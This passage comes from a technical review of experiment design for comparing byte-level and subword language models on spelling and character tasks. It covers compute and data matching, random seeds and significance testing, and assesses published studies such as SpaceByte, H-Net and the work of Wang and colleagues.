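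| Padded subword | 20 × 1,280, four blanks after each token | 373 million | 1.10 | 21.9 | 3.32 billion |
| Hierarchical byte | 4 × 512 on bytes, 20 × 1,280 on patches | 386 million | 1 in the small layers, 0.22 in the large ones | 8.4 | 0.62 billion |

The three subword models also have 126 million weights in their vocabulary tables, while the byte models have less than a million.

The small flat byte model has to be 5.5 times smaller than the reference, rather than 4.56 times, because the compute for attention over thousands of bytes shrinks more slowly than the number of weights. Attention takes about a third of the small model's compute.

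One pass through the subword backbone takes 2.42 billion FLOPs per token, so the looped model would need 5.3 passes, or five after rounding, to match the flat byte model's compute. Slagle matched compute by giving the subword models more layers, from 31 for code to 44 for stories, depending on the number of bytes per token. That also works, but it adds parameters.

The padded model processes four blank tokens after each real one and predicts the next token from the last blank. It applies the same number of layers per byte as the looped model, but spreads them over more positions. The number of blanks should be constant, because a number that varied with token length would reveal how many letters the token has.

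In the hierarchical model, patches average 4.56 bytes, so its large Transformer uses as much compute as the subword backbone. Its small networks can then use as much as the subword model's output layer, about 83 million FLOPs per byte, which is enough for roughly four layers of width 512 with a 512-byte attention window. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) also found, in a 3-billion-parameter comparison, that the two small networks used about as much compute as the subword model's output layer. Their patches were whole words, though, which are longer than tokens, and they used the saving to enlarge the backbone. At their largest scale, the hierarchical model had 9.2 billion backbone parameters and the subword model had 7.0 billion in total, a mismatch that token-length patches avoid.

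Training all six models with five random seeds would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than Limisiewicz and colleagues used to train a single model at their largest compute budget.

### Reading the results

The subword and flat byte models, which have the same backbone and read the same documents, answer the question about equal text.

The subword model is compared with three byte-level models that match its training compute. The small flat model does so with fewer parameters, the hierarchical model with fewer layers that work on letters, and the third model with less text. This third model is a branch of the flat byte run that ends after 4.7 billion bytes, when it has used as much compute as the finished subword model. The branch needs its own learning-rate decay because a checkpoint from the middle of a run scores worse than a finished model. Finding the best flat byte model for the budget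 also requires a model between the small flat model and the branch, with about 160 million backbone weights and 10 billion bytes of text.

To address the question about equal computation per character, the experiment should compare the flat byte model with both the looped and padded subword models. The small flat byte model is also relevant because it uses the same compute per byte as the ordinary subword model.

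| Scores on a character task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Flat byte beats subword, but looped subword catches up | The byte model gained from extra computation |
| Flat byte beats subword and looped subword, but padded subword catches up | It gained from extra positions |
| Both flat byte models beat all three subword models | The letters themselves help |
| Flat byte beats all three subword models, but small flat byte doesn't beat subword | The letters help, but not enough to make up for a much smaller model |
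| Small flat byte beats subword, but hierarchical byte doesn't | The letters help only if enough layers work on them |
| All six score about the same | The input unit matters little for this task at this amount of practice |

Real results will often fall between these rows. If the subword model scores 60%, the looped model 70% and the flat byte model 90%, extra passes account for at most a third of the gap. This calculation doesn't work when scores are close to 100%, because the better model has no room to show its full advantage. Each kind of task also needs to be analyzed separately, because extra passes might be enough for counting letters but not for swapping them, and an overall average would hide this.

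### What to keep equal and what to tune

The following should be the same for every model in the set:

- **Documents.** All models read them in the same order and the same number of times. Neitemeier and colleagues' program loads data by bytes, which guarantees this for models with different units.
- **Spelled-out words.** Identical documents take care of those in ordinary text. Any added exercises must also be identical, make up the same share of the data and come at the same point in training.
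- **Context in bytes.** Limisiewicz and colleagues gave every model 8,192 bytes. Wang and colleagues used 8,192 bytes and 2,048 tokens, which sounds equivalent but gives the subword model about 14% more text.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** The rate should rise and fall at the same points in the text, even though its peak may differ.

Learning rate, batch size and the scale of the starting weights need separate tuning for each model, with the same number of trial runs and an equally wide range of values. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the search should extend beyond it. Slagle tuned all the architectures in *SpaceByte* with grid and random searches. Neitemeier and colleagues set learning rates by a rule based on model width, which takes less compute but can favor the model that the rule suits better. The validation set for the trial runs should include character tasks, since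 the settings that work best for predicting ordinary text may not work best for spelling.

Any such experiment should report the number of bytes per token, because compute matching holds only for the text used to calculate it. Neitemeier and colleagues matched their models on English. When they continued training on German, the tokenizer split words into more pieces, and the subword model needed almost twice as much compute per document as the hierarchical one.

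### Practice and test questions

An experiment with a single amount of practice can't distinguish a model that learns faster from one with a higher ceiling. Four amounts would give a usable learning curve: no exercises, then 0.04%, 0.2% and 1% of the text in the last fifth of training. The 0.04% share matches Bolmo's training data, and the 1% share matches Edman and Fraser's Diluted dataset. The four versions can share the first four fifths of each run, so the whole set would take only about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, not counting the tuning.

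The test words should not appear in the exercises, as Minixhofer and colleagues ensured with Bolmo. Each word also needs a random counterpart, as in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which pairs every English word with a random string of the same length. Of 197 comparisons between the two, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

Even with this method, the random and English texts can differ in length. For one task, *SyntaxBench* assembles whole documents from random strings instead of replacing the words of a real document one by one. The random documents average 3,593 characters and the English ones 2,128, because running text is full of short words such as "the". Replacing each word in place and keeping its pattern of repeated letters is safer. For example, "little" could become "xqvvxr", which has the same length and repeats letters in the same positions.

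All models should take the test both with and without reasoning. Models of this size won't reason well unprompted, so half the exercises could have the model spell out the word before answering. Every model should have the same output limit in bytes.

### Questions, seeds and chance

On a test with n questions, an accuracy of p has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The character test of Maliyawala and Lisal had 600 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 2 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points in each direction. After fine-tuning, their byte model scored 53.7% (95% interval 49.7% to 57.6%) and their subword model scored 40.0% (36.2% to 44.0%). But each of the 12 tasks had only 50 questions, which gives a standard error of 7 points, far too large to support conclusions about single tasks.

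Because both models answer the same questions, a paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one. Maliyawala and Lisal used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each should get about half of these questions right.

Testing many tasks also raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, at least one would occur 40% of the time. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, the next by nine, and so on. Maliyawala and Lisal's second-smallest p-value, 0.00088, becomes 0.0079 and remains significant.

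None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. They estimate how the scores of two finished models would change with different questions, but another random seed would produce different models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how much this can matter. They took a subword model with 0.5 billion parameters and made copies with different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions:

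- With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format.
- With 10%, the copies formed two separate groups, one near zero and one at 25% (the level of guessing) or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better.

Character exercises that make up a small share of the training data could easily produce the same split.

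Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in models trained from scratch. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, and those that did learned it at very different times. The ability appeared suddenly, along with the attention patterns the task requires. Copying those patterns into an earlier checkpoint recovered most of the ability. Letter editing also depends heavily on attention, so a gap between two models at the end of training may only reflect which one happened to learn the right pattern first. Scores from several checkpoints would help reveal this.

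Suppose two equally good models each learn a task in half of their training runs. Comparing one run of each would then show a large but meaningless gap half the time. With five runs of each, five successes against none would be convincing (p = 0.008), but four against one would not be (p = 0.21).

Even without separate groups, the number of seeds limits precision. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per model give a 95% interval of about 7 points either way for the difference between two models. Even a test with 60,000 questions would hardly narrow it. Five seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting large effects, and smaller effects need more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that small models trained from different seeds never fully converge in their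 predictions, so the smallest models may need the most runs. Each seed should set new starting weights and a new document order, and all six models should share that order. The paper should report every run's score as well as the average.

### Winning with fewer resources

A less complete experiment can still rule out some confounds. Suppose a byte model trained with compute c, text v and n parameters beats a subword model that has at least as much of each, C, V and N. If additional resources never lower a subword model's score, then

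subword score at (c, v, n) ≤ subword score at (C, V, N) < byte score at (c, v, n)

The dominance argument applies when a byte model beats a subword model that had more compute, training text and parameters. The subword model would also lose with the byte model's smaller resources, so these differences can't have produced the win. If anything, they make the measured gap too small.

One strong test of this kind among the six runs compares the small flat byte model with the looped subword model. Both read the same text, but the byte model has less than a fifth of the backbone weights, uses less than a quarter of the compute and applies fewer layers per byte. If it still wins, the main explanations left are its letter-level input and its extra positions. The padded subword model has slightly more positions per byte than the byte model, so if the byte model beats that one too, the letter-level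 input is the more likely explanation. A group that doesn't want to train looped or padded models could use an ordinary subword model with a backbone of about 2 billion weights, which needs as much compute per byte as the flat byte model with 373 million.

Edman and Fraser use the same reasoning to compare flat and hierarchical models. Their 12-layer flat byte model averaged 62.6 on CUTE across the two fine-tuning datasets. Two 24-layer hierarchical models, each with 18 word-level layers, averaged 59.0 and 54.9, although they had roughly eight times as much compute. The flat model scored higher on both datasets, but its lead on Pure was only 2 to 2.4 points, which another seed could reverse.

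The argument applies only when the byte model wins, since a byte model that loses with fewer resources may have lost because it had fewer. It also assumes that more resources never hurt, which can be false if extra training changes the form of a model's answers or a larger model has a badly chosen learning rate. And it covers only the resources being compared. A byte model with less compute, less text and fewer parameters could still win because it had more spelling practice, rather than because it reads bytes.

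### The case against matching everything

People who choose a language model choose a whole system, and have little reason to care which part of it makes it good at spelling. Neitemeier and colleagues matched compute and accepted unequal parameter counts because compute largely determines what a model costs to train and run. This comparison is fair for someone who pays for compute, but not for someone whose hardware is short of memory. A buyer also doesn't need the byte model to exclude token superposition or n-gram tables. If these techniques help byte models more, that is an advantage of byte models. The right comparison for a buyer is between the best version of each system at the same cost, and the result applies to those systems, not to bytes in general.

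For researchers who want to know about the letters, the danger is that matching can remove what they are studying. The padded subword model is already close to doing this. If each blank also carried one letter of the preceding token, the model would receive its letters one position at a time, much as a byte model does. A tie with the flat byte model would then show only that two ways of supplying letters work equally well. Grouping bytes into patches to equalize sequence length causes a similar problem, because it removes most of the layers in which letters have their own positions.

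Gigant and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by changing one property at a time within a single byte model, which kept almost everything else the same without matching. Their method can't measure the total difference between byte and subword models, because the separate effects may not add up. But it takes much less compute than six full runs, and adding a character test would be enough to show which properties of subword tokenization affect spelling.

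## How the published comparisons measure up

None of the published comparisons meets the whole specification. The studies that match text and computation most closely report mainly prediction loss and general benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about character tasks. Those that test character tasks thoroughly usually compare models that differ greatly in computation.

The table covers ten comparisons. Text, compute and parameters describe the byte-level model relative to its subword counterpart, so "+5%" means the byte-level model has 5% more. Depth is the number of layers that run on every byte.

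| Comparison | Text | Training compute | Parameters | Depth | Practice | Character test | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slagle, 1 billion | Equal | Equal | Similar | 26 | None | None | 1 |
| Neitemeier and colleagues, 1 to 7 billion | Equal | Within 5% | Up to +40% | 6 to 8 | None | Noisy prompts only | 1 |
| Hwang and colleagues, 0.8 and 1.3 billion | Equal | Equal | Similar | 8 | None | Robustness only | 1 |
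| BLT and Llama 3 design, 8 billion | Equal | Equal | Similar, plus n-gram tables | Few | None added | CUTE | 1 |
| ByT5 and mT5 | −75% | +13% to +25% | Equal in total | All | Same fine-tuning | Pronunciation, transliteration, inflection | 1 |
| Bolmo and Olmo 3 with continued training | Nearly equal | About +40% per byte | +5% | 5 | Nearly equal | CUTE, EXECUTE | 1 |
| 27-billion-parameter conversion and original | Extra training for bytes only | Extra training for bytes only | −9% | All | No control | CUTE, EXECUTE | 1 |
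| Edman and Fraser, flat byte model | Equal | 2.2 to 3.2 times the training time | Fewer | All | Equal | CUTE | 1 |
| Maliyawala and Lisal, 350 million | Equal, same order | +2% to +6% | +5% | 2 | Equal | 600 questions | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 200 million to 3 billion | About +67% | About 4 times as much | Equal backbones | All | Same exercises | CUTE | 1 per size |

Five of the ten comparisons match both text and training compute to within about 6%. Of the byte models in these five, only BLT and Maliyawala and Lisal's model were tested on character tasks, and both are hierarchical. No study in the table matches a flat byte model with a subword model on text and compute and then tests both on spelling. None of the studies includes repeated training runs, so all the results depend partly on chance.

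### Close matching, little testing of letters

SpaceByte (Slagle, 2024) runs narrow layers on every byte. Wider layers in the middle of the network run only after a space or similar character, usually once per word. Slagle's reasoning is that the first letter of a word tends to be the hardest to predict.

Slagle controlled both the total training FLOPs and the FLOPs per byte. By the budget identity, this also fixes the amount of text. In one comparison, each model used about 728 million FLOPs per byte to run and three times as many to train. A budget of 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs was therefore enough for about 30 billion bytes with either kind of model. The two predicted text about equally well, as these results in bits per byte show (lower is better):

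| Test text | SpaceByte | Subword |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.918 | 0.908 |
| Stories | 0.833 | 0.809 |
| Scientific papers | 0.663 | 0.666 |
| Code | 0.411 | 0.400 |

This pair would have been very useful for studying spelling. SpaceByte applies 184 million weights to every byte and another 793 million about once every six bytes, which averages to about 132 million per byte. By this rough count, SpaceByte spends more than half of its computation on individual bytes, compared with about a tenth for BLT. But Slagle measured only prediction loss, so we don't know how well SpaceByte spells.

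A second comparison gave each design 10¹⁹ FLOPs and reported its best model. This matches the designs only on compute, because their best models can use different numbers of FLOPs per byte and so train on different amounts of text. On code, SpaceByte scored 0.500 (lower is better), and a subword model with a tokenizer trained on that dataset scored 0.508. With GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built for web text, the subword model scored 0.554. If the comparison had used only GPT-2's tokenizer, it would have shown a clear advantage for the byte-level model instead of a near tie.

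Context length had an even larger effect. A flat byte model whose context was no longer than its layer width scored 0.655 on code. Giving it eight times as much context, with each layer attending only to a limited window, improved the score to 0.560 at the same compute budget.

In January 2025, Neitemeier and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They trained hierarchical byte models and subword models at three sizes on the same 1.2 trillion bytes. Computation per document differed by less than 5%, but the main network of the middle-sized byte model had 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 3.1 billion in the subword model. The two kinds of model performed about equally on most of 17 general benchmarks.

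Models matched on FLOPs sometimes differed in training time. At the middle size, the byte model took 2.3 seconds per training step and the subword model took 1.6. At the largest size, the byte model was slightly faster.

The closest thing to a character test in this study is a set of damaged prompts. Neitemeier and colleagues shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, or put the whole prompt in capitals. They chose benchmarks on which the byte and subword models scored similarly with clean prompts, and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The byte models lost less with every kind of damage. With capitals, the subword models lost about three times as much.

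However, coping with misspelled text is a different skill from spelling. A model can recognize "brwon" as "brown" without being able to identify which letters changed places. These byte models may also be poor at editing because of their design. Their byte-level layers process each word separately, so while the model writes an answer, those layers can't attend to the letters of a word in the question. Information about that word has to pass through a single vector for the whole word. Edman and Fraser found that byte-level attention across the text mattered most for such tasks.

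Unlike the other two studies, the H-Net study by Hwang and colleagues included a flat byte Transformer with the same training text and FLOPs per byte as the subword model. To stay within the compute budget, the byte model had only 210 million parameters and 16 layers, compared with 760 million and 24 for the subword model. It is almost the same as the small flat byte model in the six-run design.

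The small flat model was far worse than the hierarchical models at predicting text. A version with full attention was also far worse, although it used twice as many FLOPs. If the small flat model had won on CUTE, that would have been strong evidence that access to letters helps, because the model had far fewer parameters and no advantage in text or compute. But the main comparison is in bits per byte, which is a poor measure of spelling ability.

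Hwang and colleagues also show how much the training recipe matters. Two of their byte models have the same layers, widths and rule for dividing text at spaces, but one also has extra normalization, an added projection and higher learning rates for the byte-level layers. These changes were enough for it to match the subword model, while the version without them did worse. The subword model had a standard Llama design and a learning rate set by a general rule, so a similar effort might have improved it too.

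Hwang and colleagues' version of SpaceByte was also at a disadvantage because it left out a learning-rate adjustment that Slagle had used. They acknowledge that it is not fully faithful to the original. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against SpaceByte.

### Two models trained on the same ten billion bytes

Among the experiments that test letters, Maliyawala and Lisal's (November 2026) comes closest to the specification. Both models trained on the same documents in the same order. The mix was 85% educational web text, 10% code and 5% mathematics. The learning rate depended on the number of bytes processed, so both models were at the same point in the schedule when they reached the same text.

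Each model has a main stack of 26 layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers. In the byte model, the stack runs on patches of four bytes. A small network first processes the bytes in each patch without attention and averages them into one vector. After the main stack, two more layers predict the individual bytes and can attend to the last 64 bytes, including those in earlier patches.

The subword model has a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, which average 3.4 bytes on the test text. That average is close to the byte model's patch length, so the main stack runs about equally often in both models. The byte model applies about 8.5 layers per byte and the subword model about 7.6.

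The reported 2% compute difference leaves out the network that turns bytes into patches. With that network included, the byte model uses about 6% more training FLOPs per byte. This is still small compared with the factor of four or five that normally separates flat byte models from subword models.

The character test, CharBench, is separate from Uzan and Pinter's benchmark of the same name. This test's 12 tasks include finding the first, last or nth character, counting, reversing, sorting, changing case and recognizing palindromes.

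Maliyawala and Lisal ran this test twice. The first time, the prompt included five worked examples. The second time, both models had been fine-tuned on the same 200 exercises per task, with the same learning rate. The table also shows three of the general tests. The p-values are corrected for running ten tests.

| Test | Byte | Subword | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks, examples only | 20.8% | 17.8% | 0.51 |
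| Character tasks, after fine-tuning | 53.7% | 40.0% | below 0.00001 |
| Recalling facts | 7.0% | 16.5% | 0.008 |
| Practical reasoning (PIQA) | 58.9% | 61.4% | 0.034 |
| School science (ARC-Easy, adjusted for answer length) | 32.8% | 38.4% | 0.013 |

The byte model was better at letters but worse at most other things. It had higher loss than the subword model on ordinary text, code and mathematics, and recalled fewer than half as many facts. Its advantage on letters therefore can't be explained by it being a better model overall, or by a broken subword baseline, which was the problem with the earlier pilot.

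The models were statistically tied before fine-tuning, but the byte model could have had a modest lead that 600 questions were too few to detect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +7.5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. It is very unlikely that the byte model already had a lead as large as the 13.7 points measured after fine-tuning.

Practice therefore seems to have increased the byte model's lead. This fits the earlier suggestion that each exercise helps a byte model more than a subword model. The experiment tested only two amounts of practice, so it can't show whether the subword model would eventually catch up.

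The small vocabulary probably helped the subword model. The model had only 8,000 token spellings to learn, compared with 49,152 for the models of Wang and colleagues, and its tokens were shorter, so each contained fewer letters. With a larger, more typical vocabulary, the gap in character tasks might have been wider. But longer tokens would have reduced the subword model's computation per byte, so the two models would have been less closely matched in computation.

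The main weakness is that each model was trained only once, so the tiny p-value for the fine-tuned test doesn't account for variation between runs. The difference in starting weights, discussed earlier, also remains a confound. Still, the models' text, practice and compute are similar enough that none of them plausibly explains a lead of almost 14 points.

### Byte and subword models at five sizes

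Wang and colleagues (October 2026) found a much larger gap on CUTE, but they matched their models much more loosely. They trained flat byte models and subword models from scratch at five sizes. At each size, both kinds of model had the same number of layers, the same width and the same number of training updates.

The paper describes the amounts of text as approximately equal, but this is true only without token superposition. According to the paper, its byte models use superposition unless otherwise noted, and it notes no exception for these models. They were therefore probably trained on about 67% more text than the subword models, rather than 12% less.

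The amounts of text and compute in the next table were calculated from the published settings, assuming that the byte models used superposition. They cover pretraining only.

| Size | Layers | Text, byte / subword (billion bytes) | Training FLOPs, byte / subword | CUTE, byte / subword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 16 | 100 / 60 | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ / 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 99.2 / 69.9 |
| 400M | 20 | 120 / 72 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ / 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 99.2 / 70.8 |
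| 700M | 24 | 139 / 84 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ / 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 99.5 / 73.0 |
| 1B | 28 | 159 / 96 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ / 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 99.6 / 76.4 |
| 3B | 40 | 199 / 120 | 2.3 × 10²¹ / 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 99.9 / 80.8 |

When the two models compared are the same size, the byte model has more text and about four times as much compute, and either could explain a difference in their results.

Before the test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on general conversations, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and CUTE-style tasks. Both kinds of model received this mixture, so unequal practice doesn't confound this comparison as it did the one between Bolmo and the original Olmo 3. But Wang and colleagues don't report the number of exercises or whether they excluded CUTE's test words. The scores measure what each model can do after practice and are weak evidence of what it learns from ordinary text.

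The CUTE average also understates the gap. Of its 19 question sets, five are about whole words and seven use random strings, and the subword models do well on most of these 12. On the other seven sets, which are about letters in ordinary words, the 3-billion-parameter subword model averages 52.1%.

Each model was trained only once at each size, but having five sizes partly makes up for this. The byte model leads by at least 19 points at every size, and chance is very unlikely to favor the same side so heavily five times. A fault in the shared subword recipe could still affect all five. The settings came largely from nanochat, a public project for training small subword chat models, so there is no obvious reason to think they favored bytes.

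Tests on images provide some evidence about where the advantage comes from. Wang and colleagues connected each language model to the same frozen image encoder, trained the combined models on the same images and text, and tested them on reading text in pictures. The letters in a picture reach both models as image vectors, so a byte model receives them in no finer detail than a subword model does.

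The byte models still did better at all five sizes on both reading tests. On OCRBench, which includes handwriting and meaningless strings, the byte model scored 35.1% to the subword model's 27.1% at the smallest size, and 42.4% to 34.7% at the largest. Part of the benefit of bytes may therefore come from writing an answer letter by letter. To write a string such as "ntishgcwi", a subword model has to produce a series of tokens that spells it.

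The result isn't completely consistent, though. Wang and colleagues also trained models that use only some of their weights for each unit. In this family, the 1B byte model scored lower than the subword model on OCRBench (32.3% against 33.4%) and much lower on TextVQA, the other reading test (42.5% against 50.1%). The equal-size image comparisons have the same differences in text and compute as those on CUTE.

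### A small byte model against a large subword model

Comparing a small byte model with a larger subword model removes most of the byte model's advantages. Wang and colleagues' smallest byte model had fewer resources than their largest subword model in nearly every respect, but it scored 18 points higher on CUTE.

The smallest byte model used about an eighth as much training compute as the largest subword model, by the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter for each unit. The byte model has 207 million parameters by the paper's count and trained for 50,000 updates of 1.05 million units, or 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The subword model has 3.3 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 updates of 262,144 tokens, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

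This estimate leaves out attention, which takes more compute in the byte model. With the paper's fuller formula, the figure is about a sixth. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, and all the resource figures below are calculations from their settings.

| | Byte, 200M | Subword, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, with input and n-gram tables | 0.34 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Layers | 16 | 40 |
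| Text read | 100 billion bytes (52 billion without superposition) | 120 billion bytes |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Layers per byte | 16 | 8.8 |
| CUTE average | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| Letter tasks on ordinary words | 99.6% | 52.1% |

The byte model's lead can't come from an advantage in parameters, text or total training compute, because the subword model had more of all three. This holds whether or not the byte model used superposition.

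The choice of the largest subword model matters because only that model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on clearly more text than the smallest byte model with superposition. That byte model was trained on 100 billion bytes, compared with 96 billion for the 1-billion-parameter subword model and much less for the three smaller ones.

The argument's assumption that extra resources never hurt also seems safe here, since the subword models' CUTE average rises with every increase in size.

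The comparison doesn't rule out differences in recipe, practice or layers per byte as explanations. Only the byte model had superposition and n-gram tables. Superposition seems an unlikely explanation, because it hides the order of neighbouring letters. The n-gram tables could have helped, although ByT5 was good at spelling-sensitive tasks without them. Wang and colleagues measured the prediction loss of versions without these additions but didn't report those versions' CUTE scores.

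Both models were trained on the same kind of task, but the comparison tested only one amount of training, so it can't show how well subword models could do with more.

The difference in layers per byte is the most serious of the three. The byte model applies almost twice as many layers per byte as the subword model, and it has more than four times as many positions. Running the large subword model's layers twice would give it 17.5 layers per byte, slightly more than the byte model has. If the byte model still scored higher, depth would no longer plausibly explain its advantage, but the extra positions still could.

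### When the smaller byte model doesn't win

Edman and Fraser made a similar comparison but got a different result. In their Diluted setting, the 12-layer flat byte model scored 31.2% and the 24-layer subword model, which was trained on four times as much text, scored 33.1%. With one run of each model, a difference of 1.9 points is effectively a tie.

The tie doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because the byte model was smaller and trained on less text, and either difference could have lowered its score. But it shows that a small byte model won't always beat a much larger subword model on character tasks, even after both have been trained on them.

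The scores on CUTE's paired letter and word tasks suggest why. The table gives the average score across inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping, first for letters in ordinary words and then for whole words.

| Model | Letter edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, subword, 3B | 30.7% | 98.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, byte, 200M | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| Edman and Fraser, byte, 12 layers, Diluted | 17.2% | 12.9% |
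| Edman and Fraser, byte, 24 layers, Diluted | 44.7% | 48.9% |

The large subword model of Wang and colleagues can clearly follow the instructions but fails on the letters. The small byte model of Edman and Fraser is about equally bad at letter edits and word edits. It seems to struggle with the tasks themselves, and access to letters doesn't help with that. When trained on the exercises alone, the same architecture averaged 96% on the letter edits and 87% on the word edits, so it can learn both.

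Differences in training probably account for much of this. The 12-layer byte model was trained on 1 billion words, or roughly 6 billion bytes, before fine-tuning. The smallest byte model of Wang and colleagues was trained on about 16 times as much, or about eight times as much without superposition. Edman and Fraser also used only 500 exercises per task in Diluted, although the model trained on them five times.

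With more layers and more text, the byte model's advantage returned. At 24 layers, it scored 55.8% on Diluted, compared with 33.1% for the subword model trained on the same text. But it also took more than three times as long to train, so the extra computation is again a possible explanation for its higher score.
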